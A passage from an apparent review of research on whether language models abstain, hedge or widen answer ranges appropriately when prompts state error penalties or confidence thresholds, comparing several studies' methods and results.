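In one condition, Wu and colleagues gave 0 points for a right answer or a refusal and took away 1 point for a wrong answer, so refusing was the best choice unless a model was certain of its answer. On GPQA, the models refused only 6% to 42% of the questions. They also refused some questions in the opposite condition, where wrong answers lost no points and guessing could only raise the score.

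Telling the models about the penalty improved their scores only slightly. With L at 8, the six models averaged −3.66 points per question on GPQA when the prompt didn't mention scoring and −3.47 when it did. Both averages are below the 0 that a model would score by refusing every question.

Mohamadi and colleagues found even less abstention on MedQA. Their 11 models answered the 1,273 questions under four penalties and once with no penalty, which makes about 70,000 responses, and not one was an abstention. Error rates ranged from 6% to 36%. At a penalty of 100, even a model with 6% errors loses about 5 points per question. (A caption in the paper puts every model below zero from a penalty of 5 upwards, but a model with 6% errors would still earn 0.64 points there. It would break even at a penalty of about 16.)

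GPQA, where the same models were right on only 24% to 74% of questions, produced some exceptions. GPT-4o abstained on 22 questions (4.91%) with no penalty and 93 (20.76%) at a penalty of 100. DeepSeek-Chat's abstention rate rose from 1.56% to 10.94%. Both increases were far too small. Wu and colleagues' scores imply that GPT-4o gets about 52% of GPQA right. Even if all 93 abstentions had replaced wrong answers, it would still have been wrong on about 27% of the questions and lost an average of about 27 points per question.

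In RiskEval, the abstention rate on Humanity's Last Exam barely changed as the penalty for wrong answers rose from its lowest level to its highest. Models also rarely abstained on GSM8K, but that is weaker evidence of a fault, because nine of the ten made so few mistakes that their average score stayed positive even at penalties of 10 or more.

Some recent models abstain often, so the claim that models almost never abstain no longer holds in general. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight recent models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the right answer was among the options, GPT-5.6 Terra never abstained, the Claude models abstained on 36% to 49% of responses, and ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63%. Replacing the right answer with another wrong one raised these rates by at most 11 percentage points. The prompts stated no penalty for wrong answers, so the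 experiment doesn't test whether models adjust to one, but it shows that models now differ widely in how often they abstain by default. The four models in Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA test did respond to the stated penalty, but too weakly.

### Applying the optimal rule afterwards

In RiskEval, the models' stated confidence stayed about as flat as their abstention rate when the penalty for errors rose. Confidence should stay flat, since the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is correct. This also rules out one possible explanation for the missing abstentions, that the models stated higher confidence under high penalties and so appeared justified in answering. Because higher penalties raised the confidence needed to justify an answer, the models should have abstained more often, so the failure is in how they decided whether to answer.

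Wang and colleagues measured what this failure costs by taking the decision away from the model. They kept an answer if its stated confidence was at least L/(1 + L) and otherwise counted it as an abstention. As with regret, they divided the average points by 1 + L. For a model that answers every question and gets a share a of them right, this normalised score is

(a − (1 − a)L) / (1 + L) = a − t

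where t is the break-even confidence. Always abstaining scores 0. The table shows five of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more.

| Model | Stated confidence | ECE | Policy consistency | Score with the model's decisions | Score with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.888 | 0.499 | 0.403 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | 0.761 | 0.474 | 0.119 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
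| GPT-5 nano | 0.506 | 0.479 | 0.192 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-Next-Think | 0.935 | 0.816 | 0.492 | −0.790 | −0.369 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.907 | 0.841 | 0.148 | −0.853 | −0.169 |

The rule raised the scores of all ten models, by between 0.313 and 0.685. Wang and colleagues take this as confirmation that the confidence signals are often useful and that the models don't use them. The second claim is well supported, but the first needs care. Even with the rule, every model scored below zero, which is what it would have scored by abstaining on every question regardless of its stated confidence. Most of the gain on this test comes from abstaining on many questions rather than from picking out the ones a model can answer.

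The results on GPQA Diamond are somewhat more favourable. At penalties of 10 or more, the rule raised the scores of Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2-Think to just above zero, at most 0.007. GPT-5 nano rose from −0.274 to 0.000, but its confidence almost never reached the threshold, so the rule made it abstain on almost every question. Averaged over all penalties, GPT-5 nano's score rose from 0.156 to 0.264. This is a real improvement, because the rule lets the model answer when the penalty is low and makes it abstain when the penalty is high, which it failed to do on its own.

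The rule can also lower a model's score when the model understates its confidence. GPT-5 nano, the underconfident model on GSM8K, scored 0.005 there at high penalties when it decided for itself whether to answer, and 0.002 with the rule. It was the only one of the ten models that scored lower with the rule on any of the three tests.

Wang and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, adding an instruction for the model to base its decision on its confidence and to abstain if it wasn't confident enough, so as to avoid the penalty. Abstention, regret and policy consistency hardly changed. They attribute this to a deep tendency to answer rather than to an underspecified instruction. However, the added instruction doesn't specify how confident is enough, so it doesn't help a model that can't work out that a penalty of 100 requires 99% confidence. The prompt also still includes a request for a best answer.

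### Overconfidence can look like consistency

Qwen3-Next-Think seems to do better than DeepSeek-V3.2-Think on policy consistency, the share of decisions that fit the model's stated confidence (0.492 against 0.119). It also does better on normalised regret (0.025 against 0.174). But its test score was lower (−0.790 against −0.610).

Both models answered almost every question, but Qwen stated higher confidence and appears to have been right less often. A model's accuracy is at least its average stated confidence minus its ECE, and equals that difference if the model is overconfident in every bin. The difference is about 0.12 for Qwen (0.935 − 0.816) and 0.29 for DeepSeek (0.761 − 0.474). If both models were overconfident in every bin, Qwen was right less than half as often as DeepSeek.

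An example with a penalty of 10, where the threshold is 0.909, shows how this produces the figures in the table. Suppose two models both answer every question. One is right on 12% of them and always states 93.5% confidence, while the other is right on 29% and always states 76%.

| | Right 12%, states 93.5% | Right 29%, states 76% |
|---|---|---|
| What the rule says, given the stated confidence | Answer | Abstain |
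| Policy consistency | 1 | 0 |
| Normalised regret | 0 | 0.149 |
| Normalised score | −0.789 | −0.619 |
| Points per question | −8.7 | −6.8 |
| Normalised score with the rule | −0.789 | 0 |

The first model's decisions fit its confidence perfectly because its confidence is far too high. The second model behaves the same way but claims less confidence, so its decisions contradict its confidence every time. The actual models fall between these extremes because their confidence varies from question to question and the threshold rises to 0.99 at a penalty of 100.

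The difference in score has little to do with decision-making. When two models answer every question, t cancels and the gap between their normalised scores equals the gap between their accuracies. Here the accuracy gap is about 0.17, and the score gap in RiskEval's table is 0.18.

How much the rule helps depends on how accurate a model's stated confidence is. The rule raises DeepSeek's score to −0.033 but Qwen's only to −0.369, because many of Qwen's wrong answers come with enough stated confidence to pass. Compared with always abstaining, Qwen loses 0.421 by not following its stated confidence and another 0.369 because that confidence is wrong. The corresponding losses for DeepSeek are 0.577 and 0.033. An operator who planned to apply the rule would do much better with DeepSeek, even though it has the lowest policy consistency of the ten models.

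Small differences in stated confidence near the threshold can also have a large effect on policy consistency. GPT-4.1 mini's average confidence was about 3 points below Qwen's, but its policy consistency was less than a third as high. Models favour round numbers, and at a penalty of 10, answering with 90% confidence contradicts the rule, while answering with 95% satisfies it. GPT-4.1 mini's regret was only 0.059, which suggests that in most of its contradictions, its confidence was just below the threshold.

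### Habit, belief or arithmetic?

Mohamadi and colleagues attribute models' tendency to answer despite a penalty to habits from training. Developers often train models with right-or-wrong rewards, which, like accuracy scores, never favour abstaining. On this view, a written penalty comes too late to change the habit. One of their examples fits this explanation well. DeepSeek-V3 was given an ambiguous problem about two people's salaries, with a penalty of 5 points for a wrong answer. Its reasoning noted the ambiguity and the penalty and called "I don't know" the safest reply, but it then gave a number, which was wrong. In another example, DeepSeek-R1 weighed a penalty of 25 in a similar way and abstained.

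Two selected transcripts can't establish a general cause, and none of the three penalty tests compared versions of the same model trained differently. Later results also count against the idea that models have a habit of answering that no prompt can override. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), a prompt line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91% across 12 versions of small open models, at a stated threshold of 75%.

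Other experiments show a similar contrast between the prompt's wording and the penalty's size. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 mini factual questions and offered 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. After each abstention they asked for a best guess, so they could tell whether the model had been right to withhold its answer. It withheld 48.1% of its wrong answers. Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 left that share almost unchanged, at 47.4%, but instead raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 increased it to 77.6%.

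Those two changes call for almost the same behaviour. With a penalty of 100, answering is worthwhile only above 99.4% confidence, and with a reward of 40, abstaining earns more than a correct answer. The model reacted strongly only to the reward, and even then it gave 67.7% of the answers it would have got right. So prompts can change how often the model abstains, but it wasn't comparing expected points. It may have reacted to the prominence of a large reward attached to the word "abstain".

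Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the right option from multiple-choice mathematics questions, so that abstaining was always best. With penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2 points for a wrong answer, Gemini 3 Flash picked a wrong option on 10.2%, 9.1% and 9.9% of the questions it had previously solved in every run. Dropping the instruction to abstain when no option is valid, while keeping the penalty at 1, raised the figure from 9.1% to 31.2%. The wording again mattered more than the penalty, but the range of penalties was too narrow to test their effect well. A right answer earned 4 points, so the break-even confidence rose only from 11% to 33%. A model that wrongly believed an option had a 50% chance of being right should have chosen it under all three penalties.

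A model may also act on a belief that differs from the confidence it states. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's internal probability might fit its decisions better than its stated confidence does. Kumaran and colleagues found some support for this in GPT-4o, whose abstentions depended on a confidence measured from its token probabilities. But to justify answering at RiskEval's penalty of 100, a hidden belief would have to exceed 99%, and some models were right on little more than a tenth of the questions. The models' decisions would then follow from their beliefs, but those beliefs would be even less accurate than their stated confidence. RiskEval can't distinguish between models with overconfident hidden beliefs and models whose decisions don't follow from their beliefs, but the lost points are the same in both cases.

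Wu and colleagues came closest to testing separately whether the models fail at the arithmetic. Using 100 versions of the prompt, they replaced the questions with a gamble in which the model could pick one of four boxes or decline, with the same points at stake. When a right choice earned nothing, the models declined 93% to 99% of the time, compared with 6% to 42% on GPQA. So the models could compare the payoffs when they had nothing else to do. Wu and colleagues suggest that the models can answer questions, estimate their confidence and weigh expected points, but fail to combine these skills.

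The two results are not quite comparable, because overconfident models had a much weaker reason to refuse on GPQA than in the gamble, even though refusing was the better choice in both. In that condition, picking a box at random loses 0.75 points on average, while a model that is 99% sure of its GPQA answer has an expected loss of only 0.01 from giving it.

A second experiment supports the idea that the models fail to combine their skills. Wu and colleagues split the task into three separate calls to the model. The first asked for an answer, the second for the confidence that this answer was right, and the third for a decision given the answer, the confidence and the points. At a penalty of 8, splitting the task raised the average score of the six models from −3.47 to −1.31 on GPQA and from −0.36 to 0.01 on MMLU. Asking for the same three steps in a single prompt barely helped, raising the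 GPQA score only to −3.43. Separate calls also helped two reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. On GPQA, DeepSeek-R1 went from −1.41 to −0.23 and o3-mini from −1.74 to −0.52.

Separate calls also made the models calculate expected points far more often. Without the calculation, they could wrongly answer or wrongly refuse. In one sample, a model with 95% confidence refused to answer because a loss of 8 points seemed too large. Answering was worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55 points on average, so it should have answered.

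Separating the steps doesn't remove the effects of poor confidence estimates. With separate calls, GPT-4o scored −0.05 on GPQA at a penalty of 8 but −1.12 at a penalty of 4, although a smaller penalty should raise the score. This would happen if its stated confidence usually fell between the thresholds for the two penalties, 80% for the lower and 89% for the higher. It would then refuse nearly every question at the higher penalty and answer nearly every question at the lower one, getting about half wrong. None of the six models reached zero on GPQA at either penalty, so each would have scored higher by refusing every question. At the two low penalties, where even a random guess had a positive expected score, separate calls reduced the average score because the models refused questions they should have attempted. Wu and colleagues recommend not offering the option to refuse in such cases.

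Using separate calls works, but that doesn't show whether models otherwise fail because of a habit of answering or because of trouble with the arithmetic. In the third call, the model receives an answer and a confidence level and only has to decide what to do with them. This makes the calculation easier, but it also removes the exam question, which might trigger the habit.

To separate the explanations, Moon tested models without requiring them to estimate their confidence or convert a penalty into a threshold. For each of 50 questions per model, the prompt gave the model's own earlier answer, the probability that it was correct, and a threshold, then asked whether to submit the answer or abstain. On a scale where ignoring the threshold scores 0 and following it exactly scores 1, the 12 small models averaged 0.037.

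This is fairly strong evidence that neither hidden beliefs nor penalty arithmetic fully explains the behaviour of OLMo 3, one of the four model families, because its decisions depended heavily on the probability in the prompt. Two other families, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, weighted their own estimate about as much as the stated one, so a hidden belief could still explain part of their behaviour. When Moon posed the same choice without any question or answer, the Tulu 3 models' scores rose from 0.03–0.05 to 0.30–0.51. As in the gambling experiment, they compared the numbers much better when they had no answer of their own to give.

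## Do models follow a confidence threshold written in the prompt?

If a prompt gives only an error penalty, the model must work out how confident it needs to be to answer. A prompt can instead state the confidence threshold t directly. Larger models tend to abstain more often as the stated threshold rises, but the evidence is much less encouraging about whether they abstain on the right questions and often enough.

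The most detailed evidence comes from the four-phase study by Kumaran and colleagues. They gave the same 1,000 questions to GPT-4o, DeepSeek (671 billion parameters), Qwen (80 billion) and Gemma 3 (27 billion). In the first phase the models could not abstain, and in the second they could. In the third, the researchers altered Gemma's internal activity directly. In the fourth, the models had to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold.

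### Confidence measured before abstaining was possible

The researchers rewrote questions from SimpleQA as multiple choice, with one right option and three wrong ones. In the first phase, a model had to reply with a number from 1 to 4. The researchers used the calibrated token probability of that number as the model's confidence.

Measuring confidence once the model could abstain would have distorted the result, because abstaining itself lowers the measured confidence. The model abstains by writing "5", so the four real answers share 100% of the probability with option 5. If the model puts 70% on option 5, no real answer can have more than 30%. This explains why the threshold seemed to matter so little in the GPT-4o results described earlier, where confidence was measured this way. The correlation between threshold and abstention was 0.63 when Kumaran and colleagues sorted the decisions by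 first-phase confidence, but 0.11 when they used confidence from the threshold runs.

The early measurement is imperfect because it comes from a different prompt. In the later phases, GPT-4o's first choice remained its most probable real answer on about 82% of the questions. For the other 18%, the measured confidence belongs to an answer that was no longer the most probable.

In the second phase, the prompt offered option 5 without a threshold. It also warned that some questions might have no right option and that it was better to be safe than sorry, although every question had one. The models' responses to this prompt varied widely.

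| Model | Right when it had to answer | Abstained when it could | Right, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64% | 57% | 69% |
| DeepSeek | 68% | 82% | 77% |
| Qwen | 66% | 44% | 71% |
| Gemma 3 | 55% | 27% | 57% |

Each model abstained more often on questions where its first-phase confidence was low. For GPT-4o, confidence predicted abstention about nine times as strongly as the question's difficulty did. Gemma was equally likely to answer or abstain at 38% confidence, Qwen at 68% and DeepSeek at 74%. Kumaran and colleagues report 77% for GPT-4o and say it comes from a regression on confidence alone, but the coefficients they published for that regression imply 56%.

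Using confidence in this way didn't make the models good at choosing which questions to skip. GPT-4o gave 637 right answers in the first phase and 300 in the second. Assuming its answers stayed the same, it withheld more than half of its right answers, and the accuracy of the answers it still gave rose by only 5 points.

The researchers also asked each model, in a separate run, to describe its confidence with one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These phrases barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for token probabilities. Yet in all four models, adding the phrases to token probabilities improved predictions of which questions the model would abstain on. This fits Kumaran's separate finding that stated confidence reflects commitment to an answer more than its correctness.

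### Steering the confidence signal

A correlation between confidence and abstention could have another cause, such as the topic of the question, so in the third phase Kumaran and colleagues changed the confidence signal itself. They used only Gemma, because changing the signal requires access to a model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as it processes text.

They picked 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 on which it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which it barely did. For each layer, they subtracted the average activations on the second set from those on the first, which gave a direction that should correspond to higher confidence. They then added or subtracted a small multiple of that direction, one layer at a time, while Gemma worked through 500 other questions.

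Gemma abstained on about 28% of these questions without steering. Averaged over the 11 layers where steering had a clear effect, the strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence reduced it to 7.0%. The accuracy of the answers it gave fell only from 59.2% to 53.7% between these extremes, so steering mainly changed how often Gemma answered rather than how accurately.

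This is good evidence that something inside Gemma controls abstention and can be turned up or down, but weaker evidence that it is confidence. The two sets of questions differed in the probability of Gemma's best answer (0.64 against 0.29) and also in the probability of option 5 (0.12 against 0.27), so the direction may include a readiness to abstain that is separate from confidence. The researchers took the direction from runs with an abstention option to match the setting in which they applied it, but taking it from the first phase would have been a cleaner test.

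Their analysis of the mechanism has a similar weakness, because the supposed cause and the outcome are nearly the same measurement. They attribute 67% of the effect to probability moving from option 5 to the real answers, and 26% to a change in how Gemma converted confidence into a decision. But Gemma always chose its most probable option, so it abstained whenever option 5 had more probability than any real answer.

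### Raising the threshold from 0% to 100%

In the last phase, the prompt instructed the model to silently rate the probability, from 0 to 100, that its answer was right. The model was to give its answer if its confidence was above T%, and otherwise to write "5", which meant asking an all-knowing model for advice. T ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of 10.

All four models abstained more often as the threshold rose, and first-phase confidence still predicted which questions they skipped. The table gives the fitted values of the policy described earlier, for which the ideal scale is 1. The last two columns come from the fitted curves and would be 0% and 100% for a model that followed the threshold exactly.

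| Model | Scale | Shift | Policy temperature | Indifference threshold at 80% confidence | Chance of abstaining at 80% confidence, T = 20 | Same, T = 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | −97.6 | 31.0 | 46 | 30% | 83% |
| Qwen | 1.49 | −52.3 | 29.3 | 67 | 17% | 72% |
| DeepSeek | 1.05 | −8.5 | 39.3 | 76 | 20% | 62% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.66 | 1.0 | 16.6 | 54 | 12% | 92% |

GPT-4o was the most cautious. At 80% confidence it should answer at any threshold below 80, but it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of about 46. Its scale of 1.80 means this caution shrinks as confidence grows. The threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain is about 10 at 60% confidence and about 82 at 100%. Below roughly 54% confidence, GPT-4o was more likely to abstain than to answer even at a threshold of zero.

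Moon notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the study's questions at a threshold of 10%. With four options, the most probable one always has at least a 25% chance of being correct, so a model that followed the instruction would have answered every question. A 10% threshold corresponds to a penalty of one-ninth of a point per error. At that penalty, answering every question would have earned GPT-4o about 0.60 points per question, while answering 53% of them with the second phase's accuracy of 69% would earn about 0.35.

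At high thresholds, GPT-4o had the opposite problem. The accuracy of its answers rose by only about 1.1 points for every 10-point increase in the threshold. Even if accuracy started at 70%, it would be only about 80% at a threshold of 90%. GPT-4o switched from answering to abstaining so gradually that it withheld many answers whose confidence met the threshold and still gave some whose confidence fell below it.

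Qwen showed the same caution, but to a lesser degree. A caption in the paper describes Qwen as answering too readily above 50% confidence, but the fitted values show the opposite, because its indifference threshold at 80% confidence was 67, which is too low.

DeepSeek's scale of 1.05 looks almost ideal, and Kumaran and colleagues describe the model as essentially well calibrated in its use of the threshold. But its policy temperature was the highest of the four models. When its confidence was 80% and the threshold was 95%, it still answered 38% of the time. Some of this may be noise, because DeepSeek was the only model that picked its words partly at random in this experiment.

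The published indifference thresholds also leave out the question's difficulty, which the fitted equation includes. If difficulty runs from 0 to 1, as the researchers define it, they describe a question that GPT-4o never gets right. At average difficulty, the same coefficients raise DeepSeek's threshold from 76, where its policy looks ideal, to about 96, where it would be too ready to answer. Gemma's would rise from 54 to about 62, and the other two would change by only a few points.

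Gemma had the sharpest switch and the lowest scale, giving its own confidence only two-thirds of the weight it should have had relative to the threshold. Adding confidence to a regression that already contained the threshold improved the fit slightly for Gemma (from 0.342 to 0.368, where 1 is a perfect fit) and much more for GPT-4o (from 0.105 to 0.241). The threshold in the prompt strongly affected Gemma's answers, but much of that effect was the same regardless of the question.

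### One wording out of twenty

Kumaran and colleagues found that the threshold had no significant effect on Gemma under the wording used for the other models, so they report its results from a paraphrase selected for its effect. But under the original wording, Gemma's abstention rate did rise to 34.4% at thresholds above 80%, so it seems to have responded only to high thresholds.

The chosen paraphrase, one of 20, contains the same steps in the same order as the original. It replaces "if you are more than T % confident" with "should your confidence be above", and the instruction not to output the rating yet with a mention of keeping the judgment internal. A person would hardly notice the difference, but with the new wording Gemma always abstained at a threshold of 100%.

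The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, but excluded it because it abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase. They searched for a better wording for Gemma but not for Llama, so Llama's exclusion doesn't show that it can't follow a threshold. However, the study's conclusions about how models abstain are based on the models that abstain readily.

Kumaran and colleagues wanted to know whether a model can use confidence to decide, and one prompt that works is enough to show that it can. But it is little evidence of the model's default behaviour, which is how it responds to a reasonable instruction that nobody has tuned. A user who writes a threshold into a prompt gets the default, and for Gemma that could have been either near-total compliance at the top of the range or almost no abstention below 80%.

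Small changes of format can also raise abstention without making it depend on the threshold. Moon's prompts stated the threshold in the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues. The line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention to 91% in 12 small models, but with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 slightly lowered abstention, by 0.8 percentage points.

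The models could have abstained much less at the 0.5 threshold, even though an average abstention rate near 91% left little room to abstain more at higher ones. They were right on 35% to 61% of the questions when they had to answer, so many were worth attempting at 0.5.

Without the extra line, abstention fell by 5.5 points as the threshold rose, when it should have increased. In the worst case, 40% of a model's questions had a reversal or some other pattern of decisions that no fixed set of beliefs could justify. Default abstention also differed widely. At t = 0.75, versions of OLMo 3 abstained on 48% to 70% of questions and versions of Tulu 3 on 5% to 6%. All 12 models scored below zero, because even those that often abstained got too many of their remaining answers wrong.

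Permission to abstain can be enough to change a model's behaviour. Zong and colleagues compared a prompt that only asks the question with one that also allows the model to say it doesn't know. According to Moon, an explicit "I don't know" instruction of this kind sharply reduced the share of questions that the small Llama 3 8B answered. But the larger Llama in the four-phase study almost never abstained, even when prompted to be cautious.

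### Four frontier models and an explicit scoring rule

In their *Nature* experiment, Kalai and colleagues tested more capable models and scored the results. The guide to their code, *Reproducing the experiments*, lists Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered SimpleQA's questions without multiple-choice options, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers.

In the open-rubric runs, the prompt stated the scoring rule with one of four confidence thresholds from 0 to 0.9. In a second condition, the prompt contained only the question. Because this prompt didn't mention a penalty, the researchers ran it once and scored the same answers under every penalty. Those answers don't change with the penalty, so they are a useful comparison for the open-rubric runs.

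The prompt asked the models to answer only when their confidence was above a threshold t. All four abstained more as t rose, but still scored below zero at t = 0.75 and t = 0.9, where the penalties for a wrong answer were 3 and 9. A score is negative when the accuracy of the answers given is below t, so fewer than 75% of the answers each model chose to give were right at t = 0.75, and fewer than 90% at t = 0.9.

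The shortfall wasn't always due to hard questions. Gemini 3 Pro got 71% right when the prompt told it always to guess, so it could have reached 75% by skipping just over 5% of the questions, if it would have got all of those wrong. Even if it would have got half of the skipped questions right, skipping 16% would have been enough. Under that same assumption, it would have had to skip about 48% to reach 90% at t = 0.9.

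GPT-5 needed to change its behavior more, since it got 50% of questions right when told to guess, but it clearly responded to the rule. Its score of 0.18 at a penalty of 1 means that it gave 18 more right answers than wrong ones per hundred questions. If the rule didn't raise its number of right answers above 50, it gave at most 32 wrong answers and abstained on at least 18 questions. That change was worthwhile at a penalty of 1, but GPT-5 still responded too little at penalties of 3 and 9.

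The negative scores come from runs without a safeguard. The researchers also tested runs with one, in which they asked each question twice and replaced the answer with "I don't know" if the two replies disagreed. This is a crude use of sampling agreement, and whether it helps depends on the kind of errors a model makes. The table compares two hypothetical models that each answer a question correctly on 60% of runs. One makes the same error on every wrong run, while the other's wrong runs are spread evenly over four different errors.

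| | Right | Wrong | Points at L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 60% | 40% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| Check, one repeated error | 36% | 16% | 0.36 | 0.20 | −0.12 | −1.08 |
| Check, four different errors | 36% | 4% | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0 |

Under plain accuracy (L = 0), the check can only lower the score, since it removes answers and some of them are right. The main reason to include it in an experiment about benchmarks is that it removes nine-tenths of the errors in the last row but still looks worse at L = 0. Its benefit shows up in the score at higher penalties. The check still doesn't make a model follow the threshold, because whether two replies match doesn't depend on t. It would withhold answers at t = 0, where the model should attempt every question, and at t = 0.9 it would let through an error that the model confidently repeated.

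### Why the experiments disagree

These results seem to conflict with the penalty experiments, in which most models kept answering almost every question. Some of the conflict disappears once we separate the direction in which models react from how much they react.

| Experiment | What the prompt gives | Does abstention rise? | Does it rise enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues, four models | Threshold from 0% to 100% | Yes | No, and GPT-4o abstains far too often at low thresholds |
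| Kalai and colleagues, four frontier models | Threshold, with credit for abstaining | Yes | No, scores are negative at 0.75 and 0.9 |
| Moon, 12 small models | The same rule | No, it falls by 5.5 points from 0.5 to 0.9 | No |
| Moon, with the line that names "I abstain" | The same rule | No, it changes by −0.8 points | No |
| Wang and colleagues, ten models | Penalty only | Hardly | No |

The studies also tested for different things. The four-phase study tested whether the threshold had any effect, and even a weak effect is easy to detect with 11,000 decisions for most models. DeepSeek's reaction to the threshold was highly statistically significant, yet at 80% confidence its chance of abstaining rose only from 20% to 62% over a range where it should have gone from 0% to 100%. Wang and colleagues looked for a reaction large enough to prevent losses, which a model could lack even if the threshold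 had a detectable effect.

There is still a real difference between abstention that rises with the threshold and abstention that stays flat. The best clues to the cause come from comparisons that change only a few things.

Kalai and colleagues and Moon used the same scoring rule but got different results. Moon also tried it on 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA. Like the frontier models, the four finished models in that test scored below zero at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, but none of them abstained detectably more at 0.9 than at 0.75. With so few questions, Moon could have missed a small increase. Still, the wording and the type of question were nearly the same in the two studies, so the most likely explanation is that the larger models were better at using the rule.

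Capability can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o abstained much less in one study than in another. In Mohamadi and colleagues' study, with a penalty of 100, it abstained on none of the medical questions and 21% of the science questions. In the four-phase study, it abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%.

Question difficulty explains only part of that gap. A model that is right on most medical questions may have little reason to abstain, but GPT-4o is right on only about half of the science questions, where a penalty of 100 called for abstaining on nearly all of them.

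Differences between the prompts probably matter more. Kumaran and colleagues gave the threshold as a percentage, so the model didn't have to calculate it. They also told the model to rate its confidence before deciding, which resembles how Wu and colleagues improved scores by splitting the task into steps. Abstaining was one of the numbered options and meant asking a better-informed model for help, which a model may choose more readily than saying it doesn't know. RiskEval gave only the points and asked for the model's best answer.

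Telling a model to consult its confidence isn't enough by itself. Wang and colleagues added that instruction to a prompt that gave only the penalty and saw almost no change. The stated percentage may be what matters, but the comparison can't establish this because so much else differs. A direct test would ask the same model the same questions twice, changing only whether the prompt states a 99% threshold or a 99-point penalty.

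A stated percentage wasn't enough for Moon's small models, however, and their results also seem to conflict with those of Zong and colleagues. Moon's scoring rule gave a reward of t for abstaining, and raising t had little effect, whereas GPT-5 mini withheld many more answers when Zong and colleagues raised the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40. Moon suggests that whether abstaining is rewarded matters more than the size of the reward. A simpler explanation may be that a reward of 40 exceeds the 1 point for a right answer, so abstaining is the better choice however confident the model is. With a reward of 0.9, abstaining is better only if the model is less than 90% sure, so the model has to compare its confidence with the threshold, which is the skill being tested.

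The frontier models in these threshold experiments all date from 2025 or earlier, and the evidence on newer ones is only indirect. Default abstention varied so widely in the Arctic science test that a simple average over models would be even less informative now than it was then. In Smolin and Wilder's experiment, GPT-5.6 Terra's choices hardly depended on how the prompt described the payoffs. This suggests the strongest models may have less trouble converting penalties into thresholds, although that experiment concerned uncertain events rather than the model's own answers. Testing newer models directly need not be expensive. According to *Reproducing the experiments*, the four-model experiment cost $2,778.56 in model fees, including the second run of every question and the marking.

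## Do ranges and levels of detail change with the confidence requested?

A model that needs to be more confident can sometimes give a less precise answer instead of abstaining. It can answer a numerical question with a range that widens as the requested confidence rises, or give only the year when asked for a date of birth. Experimenters can test both as they test abstention, by asking the same question at several confidence levels. The ranges of older models hardly changed with the level. Newer models widen theirs, but too little. There is little evidence that models adjust their level of detail when a prompt simply states a confidence level.

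### Coverage and the cost of a miss

Coverage is the share of ranges that contain the true value. If a prompt asks for ranges that the model is 90% sure of, coverage should be about 90%. Coverage alone is a poor score, because an infinitely wide range always contains the true value.

The Winkler interval score penalises both width and misses. For a range from l to u, the loss is

Loss = (u − l) + (2/a) × distance from the true value to the range

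Here a is 1 minus the requested level, and the distance is zero if the range contains the true value. A lower loss is better. Suppose a model answers "100 to 140" at every level and the true value is 150. The width is then 40 and the distance is 10.

| Requested level | a | 2/a | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 4 | 40 + 40 = 80 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 20 | 40 + 200 = 240 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 200 | 40 + 2,000 = 2,040 |

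Because of the factor 2/a, a model gets its best expected score by giving the range it actually believes. Raising the lower end of a range by one unit reduces the width by one unit, but adds 2/a units to the penalty whenever the true value lies below the range. These effects balance on average when the chance of the true value lying below the range is a/2, and the same holds at the upper end. The best 90% range therefore leaves a 5% chance on each side. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki et al., 2025) gives a full proof that the score is proper.

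Suppose these fixed ranges contain the truth 65% of the time. A test at the 65% level alone would show perfect coverage, even though the ranges don't change with the level requested. Coverage would be 15 points too high in a test at 50% and 34 points too low in a test at 99%.

The loss at several levels is harder to interpret because it rises with the level even for an ideal model. The next table assumes the true value follows a bell curve around the middle of the range, with a standard deviation of 21.4, so a range 40 wide has 65% coverage.

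| Requested level | Ideal width | Average loss at the ideal width | Always 40 wide | Always 95 wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29 | 54 | 56 | 96 |
| 90% | 70 | 88 | 121 | 99 |
| 99% | 110 | 124 | 846 | 135 |
| Average | | 89 | 341 | 110 |

A width of 95 is the best fixed choice for these three levels. Its average loss is not far above the ideal, although, like a width of 40, it stays the same at every level. As with abstention, a model's low average loss is evidence that its ranges depend on the confidence requested only if it is lower than the loss of the best fixed strategy.

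### Does the 99% range contain the 90% range?

Ranges for the same question should also be nested. *Confidence intervals for the Poisson distribution* (2025) calls intervals nested if the one at a higher confidence level includes all those at lower levels. For example, a model's 99% range should contain its 90% range, which an experimenter can check without knowing the true value.

Suppose a model gives 100 to 140 as its 90% range and 110 to 200 as its 99% range. The second range is wider, as it should be, but the two are inconsistent if each leaves equal chances of a value above and below it. The first would then imply a 5% chance of a value below 100, while the second would imply only a 0.5% chance of a value below 110.

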